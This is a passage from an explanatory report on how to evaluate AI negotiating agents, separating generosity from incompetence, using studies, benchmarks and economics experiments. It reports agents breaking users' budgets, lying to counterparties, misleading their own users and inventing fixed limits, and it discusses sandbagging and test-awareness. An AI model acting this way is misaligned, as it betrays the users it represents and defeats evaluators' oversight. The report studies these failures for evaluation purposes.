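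| Agent | Secured by the agent | Received by the counterparty | Lost in failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 29.9% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 26.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Fixed 30% rule | 38.7% | 61.2% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model than the others, missed almost half of the possible deals. Concern for the counterparty can't explain this, because the counterparty also got nothing from the missed deals. Doubao missed almost none and left nearly half of the surplus to the other side. These figures alone don't show whether it was being generous or bargaining poorly.

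The last row shows that a transfer is not necessarily a sign of generosity. It gives the result for a simple formula that moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit with each offer. The formula cannot care about anyone, yet it gave away more than any language model in the table. The middle column also overstates what the agents could have avoided, since no strategy could have taken the entire surplus from this counterparty. Claude Opus 4.6 did about 76% as well as the best strategy the researchers could compute.

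Zhang and colleagues also varied the counterparty's wording. Some versions of the program used language that hinted at how tough or accommodating they were, while matching versions used neutral language. The wording never changed the offer it accompanied. All 13 models secured less of the surplus when the hints were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and for nine of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The researchers attribute this to warm language leading the models to concede too much and pressure making their bargaining erratic. If they are right, tone caused part of the transfer from the user to the other side.

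The loss from delay is harder to measure. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether customers' demand was high or low. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, where each model played against itself, agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution for fully rational players.

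Whether the extra rounds were wasteful depends on how much the delay mattered. Ignoring delay, the agents realised 95.4% of the available value. Liang and Xu also told the agents that gains would shrink with every round, by 10% in the mildest case and 60% in the harshest, and the figure fell to 66.2% once that shrinkage was counted. But two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a few more messages make almost no difference to someone buying a bicycle unless another buyer is about to turn up. An evaluator should count only delay that harms the user or the seller.

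The evaluator can see waste in successful deals only if they involve at least two issues that the parties value differently. Even in the bicycle sale, the seller might have a good lock she no longer needs, and the user might be able to collect the bicycle on the day that suits the seller. An agent that pays $900 and overlooks both has missed gains that would have required almost no sacrifice from either side.

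### A car deal with ten terms

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied a negotiation with far more room for such trades. Two agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model had to agree on ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. The researchers drew each side's priorities at random and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal). They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, giving a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both.

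The agents understood the lists. Before the first offer, one informed buyer wrote in its reasoning that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan. By halfway through the negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with more than 70% accuracy.

Knowing what the buyer wanted did not help the seller, however. When only the seller had the list, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller had instructions to use the list for its own benefit and never to give up what the buyer wanted without getting something in return. But sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price, within $1,000, as sellers who got their way.

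In the deals that closed, the seller lost an average of 0.044 and the buyer gained 0.069, but the proportion of negotiations that failed also rose from 13% to 22%. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, the buyer's average hardly moves, from about 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. On that calculation, the buyer received none of what the seller lost. The increase in failures might be chance, given only 100 negotiations per condition. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, failures did not increase and the buyer still gained 0.070. An evaluator should calculate the split both with and without the failed deals, because leaving them out can make a loss that benefited no one look like a transfer to the buyer.

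Generosity doesn't convincingly explain the transfer either. The opening price predicted the final price much better than either side's concern about price did, so a seller could end up with a poor price just because someone opened low. The instructions also stressed the importance of reaching a deal and, in the later rounds, urged the agents to converge, which would lead an agent to make concessions even if it gave no weight to the buyer's interests.

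The deals that closed were also wasteful. Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each one was from the nearest efficient deal, using the two sides' scores as coordinates. In a second set of negotiations, the average distance was 0.084 when neither agent knew the other's priorities and 0.053 when both did. Some of the waste therefore came from ignorance, and it would be unfair to blame an agent for missing a trade it could not have discovered. An evaluator who wants to test the agent's skill should first tell it what the other side wants.

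The waste that remained among informed agents is harder to excuse. When they had to write down something to concede and something to demand in return before every offer, the average distance stayed about the same, at 0.058, and failures rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable by itself, but the second undid the first. Both models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may well trade better.

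### Deals worse than no deal

An agent can give away so much that its user would have been better off without a deal. In the supply-chain study, Liang and Xu told agents to reject any contract that would lose them money, but in 6.5% of the main negotiations, one side accepted such a contract. The rate was 19.2% for the providers' weakest models, 0.6% for the middle ones and zero for the strongest. Most cases came from GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. These were the only two of the nine models without a built-in ability to reason before answering.

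In 109 of these 138 contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from selling the goods. A buyer that expects to earn $2,100 and pays $2,300 is $200 worse off than if it had walked away, but that $200 goes to the seller. Splitting the loss into transfer and waste would therefore classify the overpayment as a transfer, just like a deliberate gift. Miscalculation is a much better explanation than a gift, given the agents' instructions and the concentration of cases in two weak models. So the evaluator should check separately whether the user ended up worse off than with no deal.

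An AI negotiator can give the other side a large gain, with almost no value wasted, for reasons that have little to do with concern for that side. When Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, played both sides, the pair realised 98.7% of the available value, but the seller kept less than 9% of it and the buyer took the rest. Against Google's Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max kept 21% of the surplus when selling and 61% when buying. If the model cared about its counterparties, it should have left more for sellers too. Liang and Xu suggest that it is quick to concede specifically as a seller, although they can't say what in its training caused this.

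### Breaking the user's limit

When the iPhone buyer's agent paid $900 on a $500 budget, the extra $400 was a transfer, because the seller received all of it. The buyer may still have been no worse off than without the phone, since someone with only $500 to spend may value the phone at $1,000. But the agent had no authority to spend more than $500. An evaluator should record a broken limit as a separate warning sign, however the gains were divided.

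The iPhone example reported by Stanford HAI illustrates a wider finding in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The study had nine models haggle over the prices of cars, electronics and property, with budgets ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. The buyer's instructions said never to exceed the budget. The share of negotiations in which the agent did so ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Every breach came when the budget was below the retail price, often in cases where the agent should have walked away.

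Weaker negotiators generally broke their limits more often, which suggests incompetence more than sympathy. But an agent that respects its limit may still be incompetent. GPT-4o-mini had the best record of respecting limits here, yet it accepted loss-making contracts more often than any other model in Liang and Xu's study and missed almost half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench. Judging whether a contract will be profitable takes more calculation than comparing a price with a stated budget, so a thorough test should include limits that the agent has to work out for itself.

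An agent can also lose its user money while staying well within the user's limit. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets won smaller discounts on the same products, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. Many agents accepted the first price that fell below the budget. Some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. All of this money went to the seller because the agent had treated the user's maximum as a target.

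### When an agent is both generous and clumsy

One objection to this method is that waste does not prove a lack of concern. An agent might sincerely want to help the flatmate and still divide the collections badly.

A user's loss can be part transfer to the other side and part waste, so the two should be measured separately. Suppose the agent gives the flatmate all of the records and keeps a quarter of the cookbooks for the user. The user gains $5 and the flatmate gains $65. Compared with a deal in which each gains $60, the user is $55 worse off and the flatmate is $5 better off. The cheapest way to give the flatmate that extra $5 would have been to hand over a quarter of the records, which would have cost the user $15. So $15 of the user's shortfall is transfer and $40 is waste, and generosity can explain at most the $15.

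The waste weakens the case that the agent gave up the $15 out of generosity, because an agent that can lose $40 by mistake can easily lose another $15 the same way. If the agent had wasted nothing and given up exactly $15, the evaluator would have more reason to think the gift was deliberate.

A subtler version of the objection is that a deal that looks wasteful may have had a benefit the evaluator didn't count. Perhaps the flatmate was exhausted and the agent settled quickly to spare her another hour of discussion. If ending the conversation was worth more to her than the better division, the quick deal was not wasteful. The evaluator can correct for this by including such benefits in each side's gains before calculating the split. This will seldom make much difference when both negotiators are AI agents, because they can finish in seconds without tiring anybody.

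The evaluator can also remove the waste and see whether the agent still gives. Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of negotiation analysis, proposed in 1985 that parties who had reached an agreement should let a third person look for one that both preferred. He called the result a post-settlement settlement. Here the evaluator could offer to replace (5, 65) with (45, 65), which gives the user three quarters of the records and leaves the flatmate just as well off. Any agent that cares about its user should accept. The evaluator could then offer (60, 60) as well, and explain that the flatmate would agree to either deal and that nothing is binding yet. If the agent takes (60, 60), the original gift was probably an accident. If it prefers (45, 65), it has turned down $15 for its user so that the flatmate can have $5 more, and lack of skill no longer explains the choice.

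## Testing whether the agent could have bargained harder

Offering a better deal after the fact works for records and cookbooks, but the bicycle negotiation is only about price, so no other price would be better than $900 for both sides. To find out whether the agent could have paid less, the evaluator has to rerun the negotiation and tell the agent to bargain harder.

### The best-effort comparison

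The evaluator runs the same agent against the same simulated seller under two sets of instructions. The first is whatever the user normally says, such as "Buy me that bicycle, up to $1,000". The second adds a sentence like "Get the best deal you honestly can for your user", and the deal the agent gets with it is its best-effort result. Everything else should stay the same, including the seller's mention of the rent, opening price and $600 floor, and neither side should remember earlier runs.

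If U is the agent's average share of surplus under the usual instructions and B is its average under the best-effort instruction, then

avoidable loss = B − U.

Suppose the agent pays $900 on average by default and $700 when told to do its best. Its share of the $400 surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so by default it gives up $200 that it could have won. The seller still gets $100 of the surplus at $700, but the evaluator shouldn't count that as a concession, because nothing suggests that this agent could have won it.

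One run of each version isn't enough, because language models vary from run to run. If prices typically scatter by about $80 around their average, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√2 × 80 / √n,

where n is the number of runs of each version. With five runs each, that is about $51, and even a gap of $100 could be luck. With 50 runs each it falls to $16, and luck is no longer a serious explanation for a gap of $200.

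The evaluator should also count failed negotiations and report how often each version closes a deal, as well as its average share. An agent told to do its best might get the bicycle for $700 in seven runs out of ten and lose it in the other three. Its average share would be 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53, which is much better than a certain 0.25. But a user who needs a bicycle by Monday might prefer the certainty, and an agent that paid $900 to make sure of the sale was arguably serving that user well.

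### What a high or low result leaves open

Suppose the best-effort average is $880. Then the agent could have saved its user only about $20 by bargaining harder, so at most $20 of what it conceded can be principled. It may have conceded the rest because it bargains badly or because the seller wouldn't go lower. The evaluator can check by sending a stronger agent to the same seller. If the stronger agent pays $700, a lower price was available and the original agent couldn't reach it. If every agent pays about $880, the evaluator has no grounds for calling the original agent incompetent.

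The stronger agent's $700 does not make the original agent's concession avoidable, however, because it shows only what the seller would accept.

A best-effort average of $700 rules out inability as the main explanation for the $900, but several other explanations remain. The agent may have cared about the rent and set that concern aside when told to focus on its user. It may have been careless, and tried harder only when told that the result mattered. A sycophantic agent could improve just as much, since the instruction makes it clear that firmness will please the user. And an agent that believed a false story about rent might now bargain hard while still believing it.

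The usual instructions may also have been unclear. "Buy me that bicycle, up to $1,000" can mean that the user wants this bicycle and isn't fussy about the price. An agent that read it that way would pay less once it was told that price mattered. The $900 it paid earlier would then not have been a kindness to the seller, or much of a failure to represent the user.

So the comparison can rule out generosity if the agent had no better deal available, but it can't show that a concession was generous. It also limits how much generosity can explain. If the agent pays $820 when it bargains as hard as it can, $80 of the $900 was avoidable, and generosity accounts for at most that $80, however much sympathy the agent expressed in the chat log.

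### Scoring the process as well as the price

How an agent negotiates can narrow the remaining explanations. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an open-source set of tests, scores both the deal an agent gets and the work it puts in. The deal score, called "outcome optimality", runs from 0, the counterparty's preferred possible outcome, to 1, the user's. When the negotiation is over a single price, this score equals the share of surplus.

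The due diligence score rates the agent's work by comparing each of its decisions with what a fixed "reasonable-agent" policy would have done at the same point. The policy gathers the relevant information before acting, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when better options have run out. An agent that matches the policy in seven of ten decisions scores 0.7. Microsoft added this score because an agent can accept the first offer it sees and still do well if the offer happens to be good. In Microsoft's earlier simulated marketplace, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

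Dividing each score at 0.5 gives four kinds of result:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or above | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

The tests cover two tasks. In the marketplace tests, the agent buys one product from a seller whose opening price is always above the most the user would pay, so it has to bring the price down. In the calendar tests, the agent manages one day of a user's calendar and answers a meeting request. The time first requested always clashes with an existing event, but at least three other slots are free on both calendars. Each slot has a value to the user between 0 and 1, and the requester values the slots in reverse, so a better slot for one side is worse for the other, as with price.

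Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step, and three models set to reason at length: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The counterparty was always Gemini 3 Flash on a medium setting. It made the first proposal, and the two sides had at most ten rounds. The agents nearly always booked the meeting or bought the product.

In the marketplace, outcomes for all four models clustered around zero, meaning the seller took almost all of the surplus. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of these tasks, neither gathering information nor advocating for its user. The other three were ineffective in roughly 90%, negotiating diligently but still getting almost nothing.

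The models did better on calendar tasks. Every model was robust in more than half of them, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. Microsoft also reports that the average calendar outcome fell below the midpoint. For Gemini, both can be true only if many of its good outcomes barely reached 0.5, or if the figures come from different sets of runs.

### Could an ineffective agent be a generous one?

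Microsoft reads a diligent process with a poor outcome as a gap in capability. That is a reasonable default, but a deliberately generous agent could end up in the same cell of the table. Suppose the bicycle agent looks up what similar bicycles cost, opens at $620 and holds out through several counteroffers. Then it learns about the rent and lets the price rise to $900 over its last three decisions. If its first seven decisions matched the policy, its due diligence is 0.7 and its outcome is 0.25, so it would be classified as ineffective. If it had learned about the rent at the start and given way at once, it would have been classified as negligent.

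One of Microsoft's calendar examples is open to the same doubt. GPT-4.1 first proposed the user's favourite slot, then gave in early and accepted a poor one. It may have run out of arguments or been trying to avoid friction, but an agent considering the other person's schedule would have left a similar record. Microsoft acknowledges that its scores don't account for relationships and that compromise is sometimes right, for example when pushing a senior executive too hard over a meeting might damage a relationship the user values.

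Generosity is still a poor explanation of the marketplace results. When Gemini 3 Flash bought from a copy of itself on a lower reasoning setting, the seller took nearly all the surplus. A model that cared about its counterparties would have left something for the buyer too. The set-up may matter more, because every seller opened above the user's limit, and an agent that treats getting under the limit as success will stop there. Zhu and colleagues also saw this habit in buyers haggling over cars and electronics.

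Microsoft's prompts come close to a best-effort comparison. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools, while the defensive prompt also instructed the agent to consult every available source and press for the best possible outcome for the user. GPT-5.4 improved most, gaining 0.21 with calendars and 0.12 in the marketplace. A gain of 0.12 would be $48 of the bicycle's $400 surplus. GPT-5.4 could have avoided that much of its loss, but the rest remained even when Microsoft told it to do its best. The other two models improved less than GPT-5.4 but more than GPT-4.1, which barely improved, so incompetence is by far the most likely explanation for GPT-4.1's results.

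The evaluator can learn more by scoring due diligence under both sets of instructions. If the agent gets a better price and its diligence also rises, it was probably careless before, since it knew how to prepare and hadn't. If its diligence was high under both and only the last few concessions differ, carelessness is less likely, but a wish to please would explain the result as well as concern for the seller would.

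Microsoft also tested the agents against counterparties that tried to manipulate them. Some counterparties used carefully designed strategies to apply pressure or probe for information, while others used whimsical, unpredictable tactics meant to resemble new forms of social engineering. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents rarely refused to negotiate with these counterparties when scheduling meetings. They refused more often in the marketplace, and Microsoft suggests that bad intentions are harder to spot in a sociable setting. When GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash went ahead with the calendar negotiations, they got substantially worse outcomes.

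Marketplace outcomes were about as low with manipulative sellers as with honest ones. Honest sellers had already taken nearly everything, so the agent had little left to lose, and the result isn't evidence that it resisted manipulation. To measure the damage a manipulative counterparty does, an evaluator needs a negotiation in which the agent does reasonably well against an honest one.

### What changes when the user takes part

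Adding a single sentence may not get an agent to bargain as well as it can. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu et al., 2026) measured how much more agents earn when a user talks to them during the negotiation. The study covered 11,200 runs, using eight models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families and seven games, including selling a bicycle, splitting $100 and dividing up camping supplies. The same model played both sides. In the ordinary version, each agent read a description of its user's preferences. In the other, one agent could consult a user, simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra, who briefed it at the start, answered its questions and had to approve the deal.

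Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in the simplest price game and 12.4% in the bicycle sale. There was no significant gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where, as Pan and colleagues point out, success depends on finding good trades as well as on being firm. Agents with a user averaged 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. Agents in the ordinary version already had the user's preferences, so better information about what the user wanted can't explain the extra money.

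Pan and colleagues then reduced the user's involvement. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user gave the opening briefing and afterwards said only things like "I'll leave it to you", and it disappeared when the user was passive from the beginning. A user's presence alone evidently did not make agents earn more.

Some of the gain may have come from the model playing the user rather than from the agent's own ability. GPT-5.6 Terra played the user and advised agents that ran on other models, some of them probably weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, gained the most, at 19.0%. But Terra itself gained 9.6% when another copy of Terra played its user, so advice from a stronger model can't explain all of the gain. Having a user didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 5's average gain of 1.7% could be chance, and it earned 22.9% less with a user in a game about a service contract.

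This experiment varied the user's involvement, not the instruction to do one's best, so it doesn't measure avoidable loss directly. But it suggests that an agent can perform below its ability when it has only written instructions. Before deciding that the bicycle agent couldn't have paid less than $880, the evaluator should brief it as an attentive user would, give it a target price and answer its questions. The briefing should contain only what a real user would know, because telling the agent the seller's floor would change the negotiation being tested.

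### Gains won by deceit

The agents also behaved worse when they had a user. Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol check the transcripts for false statements about the negotiation, invented urgency and offers outside the game's terms. Agents did at least one of these things to the counterparty in 5.5% of runs with a user and 2.6% without one. They misled or pressured their own user in 14.3% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Even with a passive user, the average was 8.6%.

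Agents with a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit more often, in 17.35% of runs compared with 2.92% for agents without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

There is no sign that the agents earned their extra money by deceit. The correlation between misconduct and earnings was 0.08 for invented limits and never above 0.03 for other kinds of misconduct. But lies may work better outside these games. A bicycle seller who believes that $700 is all the user has may well accept it.

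A best-effort result should therefore exclude any gains from deceit. Suppose the agent gets the bicycle for $700 when it falsely claims that $700 is the user's limit, and for $780 when it doesn't. Its best honest result is $780. If the evaluator used $700 as the benchmark, an honest agent that paid $780 would appear to have given the seller $80, when it had only declined to lie. The result should also exclude gains from false statements the agent made by mistake, since the user is no more entitled to those than to gains from deceit.

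If false claims occur in 5.5% of runs and each raises the agent's share by 0.3, they raise its average share by less than 0.02. If they occur in 17% of runs, they raise it by about 0.05, or $20 on the bicycle. Discarding the dishonest runs may bias the average, because Pan and colleagues found misconduct more often in long negotiations, and those may also be the ones in which the agent held out for a good price. It is safer to restart each dishonest run from the message before the false statement, instruct the agent to stay truthful, and use the price it gets then.

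A user's consent doesn't authorise an agent to be generous to the seller if the agent got that consent by lying. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

### Changing the orders in the book exchange

According to Realtid, 201 employees took part in Anthropic's September 2026 book exchange. Each ranked ten books so that Anthropic could score how well their agent had represented them. The company then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. An evaluator doing a best-effort comparison would want similar re-runs in which only the agents' instructions change, although "be ruthless" is a rather different instruction from "get the best honest deal".

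The ruthless agents' lead of only 0.02 may mean that the considerate agents gave away very little. It may also mean that ordering an agent to be ruthless doesn't make it any better at getting what it wants, which would fit with Project Deal, where Anthropic found no measurable benefit from aggressive instructions. In that case, the small gap doesn't show how much kindness gives away, because the agents were already getting about as much as they could.

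The agents may also have been pushing for the wrong books. Anthropic concluded that they traded well and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Suppose an agent that ranked 61% of pairs correctly held out for 100 swaps it considered improvements. About 61 would please its user and 39 would disappoint them, a net gain of 22, so hard bargaining would bring the user roughly a fifth of the benefit the agent expected. The true ratio is probably better, since agents are presumably more reliable about books that a user would love or hate. Still, users could end up almost equally satisfied with a considerate agent and a ruthless one, even if the ruthless one bargained much harder.

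An evaluator who doesn't give the agent the user's real ranking needs to score a best-effort test twice, once by the user's ranking and once by the agent's, because only the agent's ranking shows what it believed it was giving up.

### Agents that concede by habit

Some agents make soft offers to everybody, which can look like generosity in a single chat log. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built program in a trading game. Three players each began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player privately valued the other colours at between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing swaps, three each, and the others could accept or refuse. People played only with people, and each kind of AI only with its own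 kind, from the same starting positions.

The program worked out which swaps the others would probably accept and proposed the one it stood to gain the most from. Its offers were greedy and often refused, yet groups of these programs achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, language models reached 62% and people 59%, but they bargained differently. People made offers that looked fair, and the other players refused them more often. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

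A wholly selfish agent can have good reason to make such offers. An offer that would gain it $2 and has a 90% chance of acceptance is worth $1.80 on average, while a greedier one that would gain $4 with a 40% chance is worth $1.60. An agent that expects greedy offers to fail will therefore concede even if it gives no weight to the other side's interests. If it is wrong about the chances, and the greedy offer would succeed 60% of the time, its misjudgement loses it money on average. The program's results suggest that the language models were too cautious in this way, although group totals can't show how much any single player gave up.

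Both language models date from May 2024, so they are poor evidence about current ones. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and found a quite different style. The models tended to start from one extreme of the bargaining range and stick to fixed points whether or not they had the stronger bargaining position, whereas people adapted to the situation. Neither style looks much like concern for a counterparty.

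Concession styles can also change. The newer models that Pan and colleagues tested conceded in smaller steps in most games once a user was involved. If the bicycle agent's offers become firmer under the best-effort instruction, the evaluator knows the agent could have bargained harder. If they stay soft, the agent probably conceded the $900 out of habit and would have done the same with any seller.

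### When the agent's best isn't its best

If the instruction in a best-effort test is poorly worded, the agent bargains below its ability, and the evaluator mistakes an avoidable concession for an unavoidable one. It is therefore sensible to try a plain request, a request with advice on tactics, and an active simulated user. Qian and colleagues also tried having the model draft several proposals and choose among them in a separate step, which would suit a best-effort test too.

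When an evaluator tries many prompts, the one with the best average price may have come out ahead by chance. If prices have a standard deviation of $80 and each prompt gets 50 runs, the standard error of each average is about $11. With eight equally good prompts, chance alone would make the best one look about $16 better than it is. The evaluator should pick the winning prompt from one batch of runs and measure its price in a fresh batch.

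An agent might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that language models could, when told to, do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on other subjects. It is much less clear whether a negotiating agent would do something similar without being told. It could have a motive if it recognised the best-effort instruction as a test and thought hard bargaining might lead its developer to train the generosity out of it. A simpler possibility is that it keeps giving weight to the seller's rent despite the instruction. In both cases, the evaluator would mistake the agent's unwillingness to pay less than $880 for poor bargaining.

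One check is to ask the same model for advice on the negotiation and compare that advice with how it bargains. If it recommends offering $650 and paying at most $720, but agrees to $880 when it negotiates, it could evidently identify a lower price as realistic. It may still have been unable to carry out the plan.

A developer can go further and train a copy of the agent on a few good negotiations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues studied models made to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to restore it. If a few examples bring the bicycle price down to $700, the agent could probably have bargained that well before the training. If it takes thousands, the training has most likely taught the copy something new, and the original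 agent's $880 should be treated as its best effort.

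## Separating kindness from confusion

If the best-effort test brings the bicycle's price down to $700, the evaluator knows that the agent could have saved its user $200. The agent may have left that money with the seller on purpose or by mistake. Economists faced the same problem in the 1990s, when people in their experiments kept giving money to strangers and nobody could tell how many of them understood what they were doing. Evaluators can adapt the tests those economists devised to AI agents.

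### Mistakes that look like gifts

In a public-goods game, each member of a group privately decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, gave students 60 tokens a round in groups of five. Each token a student kept earned that student one cent. Each token in the pot earned half a cent for every player, so contributing a token cost the student half a cent and gave the other four players a total of two cents. Anyone who wanted only money should have contributed nothing, yet people in such games usually start by contributing about half their tokens.

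Andreoni pointed out that you can't tell a kind player from a confused one in the ordinary public goods game. Nobody can contribute less than zero, so a selfish player who misunderstands the rules can only err by giving too much, which looks like kindness. An agent haggling to buy a bicycle has nearly the same bias. Its best-effort price is roughly the lowest it can get, so most of its mistakes will raise the price and look like gifts to the seller.

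To estimate how much of the giving came from confusion, Andreoni divided 120 students among three versions of the game, each lasting ten rounds. The first was the ordinary game. In the second, he paid players according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Players still earned the most by contributing nothing, but the group's total pay was fixed, so cooperation could not make the group better off. Players in this version also learned their rank, which might itself change their behaviour, so the third version told players their rank but paid them as in the ordinary game.

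| Version | Tokens contributed | Players contributing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Players learn their rank | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Players learn their rank and it sets their pay | 12.6% | 25.5% |

About a quarter of players contributed even when the group could gain nothing, which Andreoni attributed to confusion. The proportion was 31 percentage points higher when cooperation benefited the group, and he attributed that difference to kindness. The remaining 15.5 points disappeared once players learned their rank, so they could reflect either kindness or confusion. Averaged over the rounds, kindness explained between 43% and 67% of decisions to contribute, depending on how one classifies the ambiguous ones. Confusion explained 81% of decisions to contribute in the first round and 14% in the last.

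The method can misclassify people. One student whose pay depended on rank contributed nothing for the first half of the game and then gave everything away to "give others a chance". That was plainly kindness, but it counts as confusion in Andreoni's figures.

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002), 20 students played a public goods game in groups of four, and 32 others each played it with three computers. The researchers fixed the computers' contributions in advance and announced their total before every decision, so that no student could hope to influence them. Students with human partners contributed 52.8% of their tokens, and students with computer partners contributed 28.6%. If people are equally confused in both games, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of the giving in the game with human partners.

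That assumption may be wrong. Houser and Kurzban underestimated confusion if the game with computers is easier to understand, and overestimated it if some students disbelieved the instructions, wanted to save the experimenters money, or feared looking greedy. Still, experiments with two quite different designs found that confusion accounted for about half of all giving among university students who played for cash and heard the rules read aloud.

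### Taking away the person who benefits

An evaluator can run the bicycle negotiation so that nobody gains from a higher price. The user must still have something at stake, or the agent has no reason to bargain. For example, a program can bargain for the seller by fixed rules, with the seller receiving $600 whatever price it reaches. The user pays the full negotiated price, but the evaluator cancels anything above $600, so nobody receives it. The evaluator tells the agent all this before it starts.

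Explaining where the money goes might make the agent focus more on money, regardless of who receives it. In Andreoni's experiment, telling players their rank cut contributions by almost half. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison in which the agent reads an equally detailed explanation and faces the same program, but the seller receives the whole price. The agent should also know that the program follows the same rules in both versions. Otherwise, it may bargain harder when the seller's pay is fixed because it expects less resistance.

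Suppose the average prices come out like this:

| Version | Average price |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiation | $900 |
| Explanation given, seller receives the full price | $880 |
| Explanation given, nobody receives the excess | $800 |
| Best-effort result | $700 |

The agent gave up $200 that it could have saved. It gave up $80 of this only when somebody would receive the money, so that part could be kindness. It conceded another $100 even when nobody could benefit, so concern for the seller can't explain it. The remaining $20 disappeared with the explanation and could be kindness or confusion.

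A principled concession has to depend on what the counterparty stands to gain. A kind agent might concede out of habit even when nobody benefits, but that concession wouldn't be principled. The $80 also needs more testing, because an agent that wants to seem kind has less reason to pay extra when the seller gets nothing.

### When the agent thinks nobody is real

This test depends on the agent believing that a real person gets the money in one version. A language model has good reason to doubt this, since most sellers in evaluations are simulated. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use well above chance, though not as well as people could. An agent that assumes every seller is simulated might think there is nobody to help in either version.

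If the agent pays the same price in both cases, the evaluator can't conclude that it doesn't care about sellers, because it may care about real ones and think it hasn't met any. A difference between the two prices is more informative, because kindness would give an agent no reason to pay different prices if it were certain that neither seller existed. Even then, the agent may be acting out the kindness it thinks the evaluator is looking for.

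The best remedy is to have the agent's concessions benefit a real person. Economists often have people make many decisions and then carry out one at random for real money. Similarly, an evaluator could tell the agent, truthfully, that one in every hundred negotiations will settle an actual sale. This would be affordable even with thousands of runs. If an agent concedes much more when real sales are possible, tests with invented sellers have underestimated its concern for the seller.

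The evaluator can also show each scenario to a separate copy of the model, ask how likely the seller is to exist, and drop the least believable scenarios. The copy's answers may not match what the negotiating agent assumed, but evidence from inside the model, such as features linked to giving, might help. Without such evidence or a real beneficiary, the evaluator should treat a result of "no difference" as inconclusive.

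### Does giving follow its price?

Confusion should also produce inconsistent choices. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student under eight or eleven different budgets. A token was worth one to four points to each person, so the price of giving (the points the giver loses for each point the other person gains) ranged from 0.25 to 4. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision at ten cents a point.

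Students gave less as the price of giving rose, passing on 37% of their tokens at a price of 0.25, about 23% at 1, and 8.5% at 4. But averages can hide confused individuals, so Andreoni and Miller checked whether each student's choices were consistent with one another.

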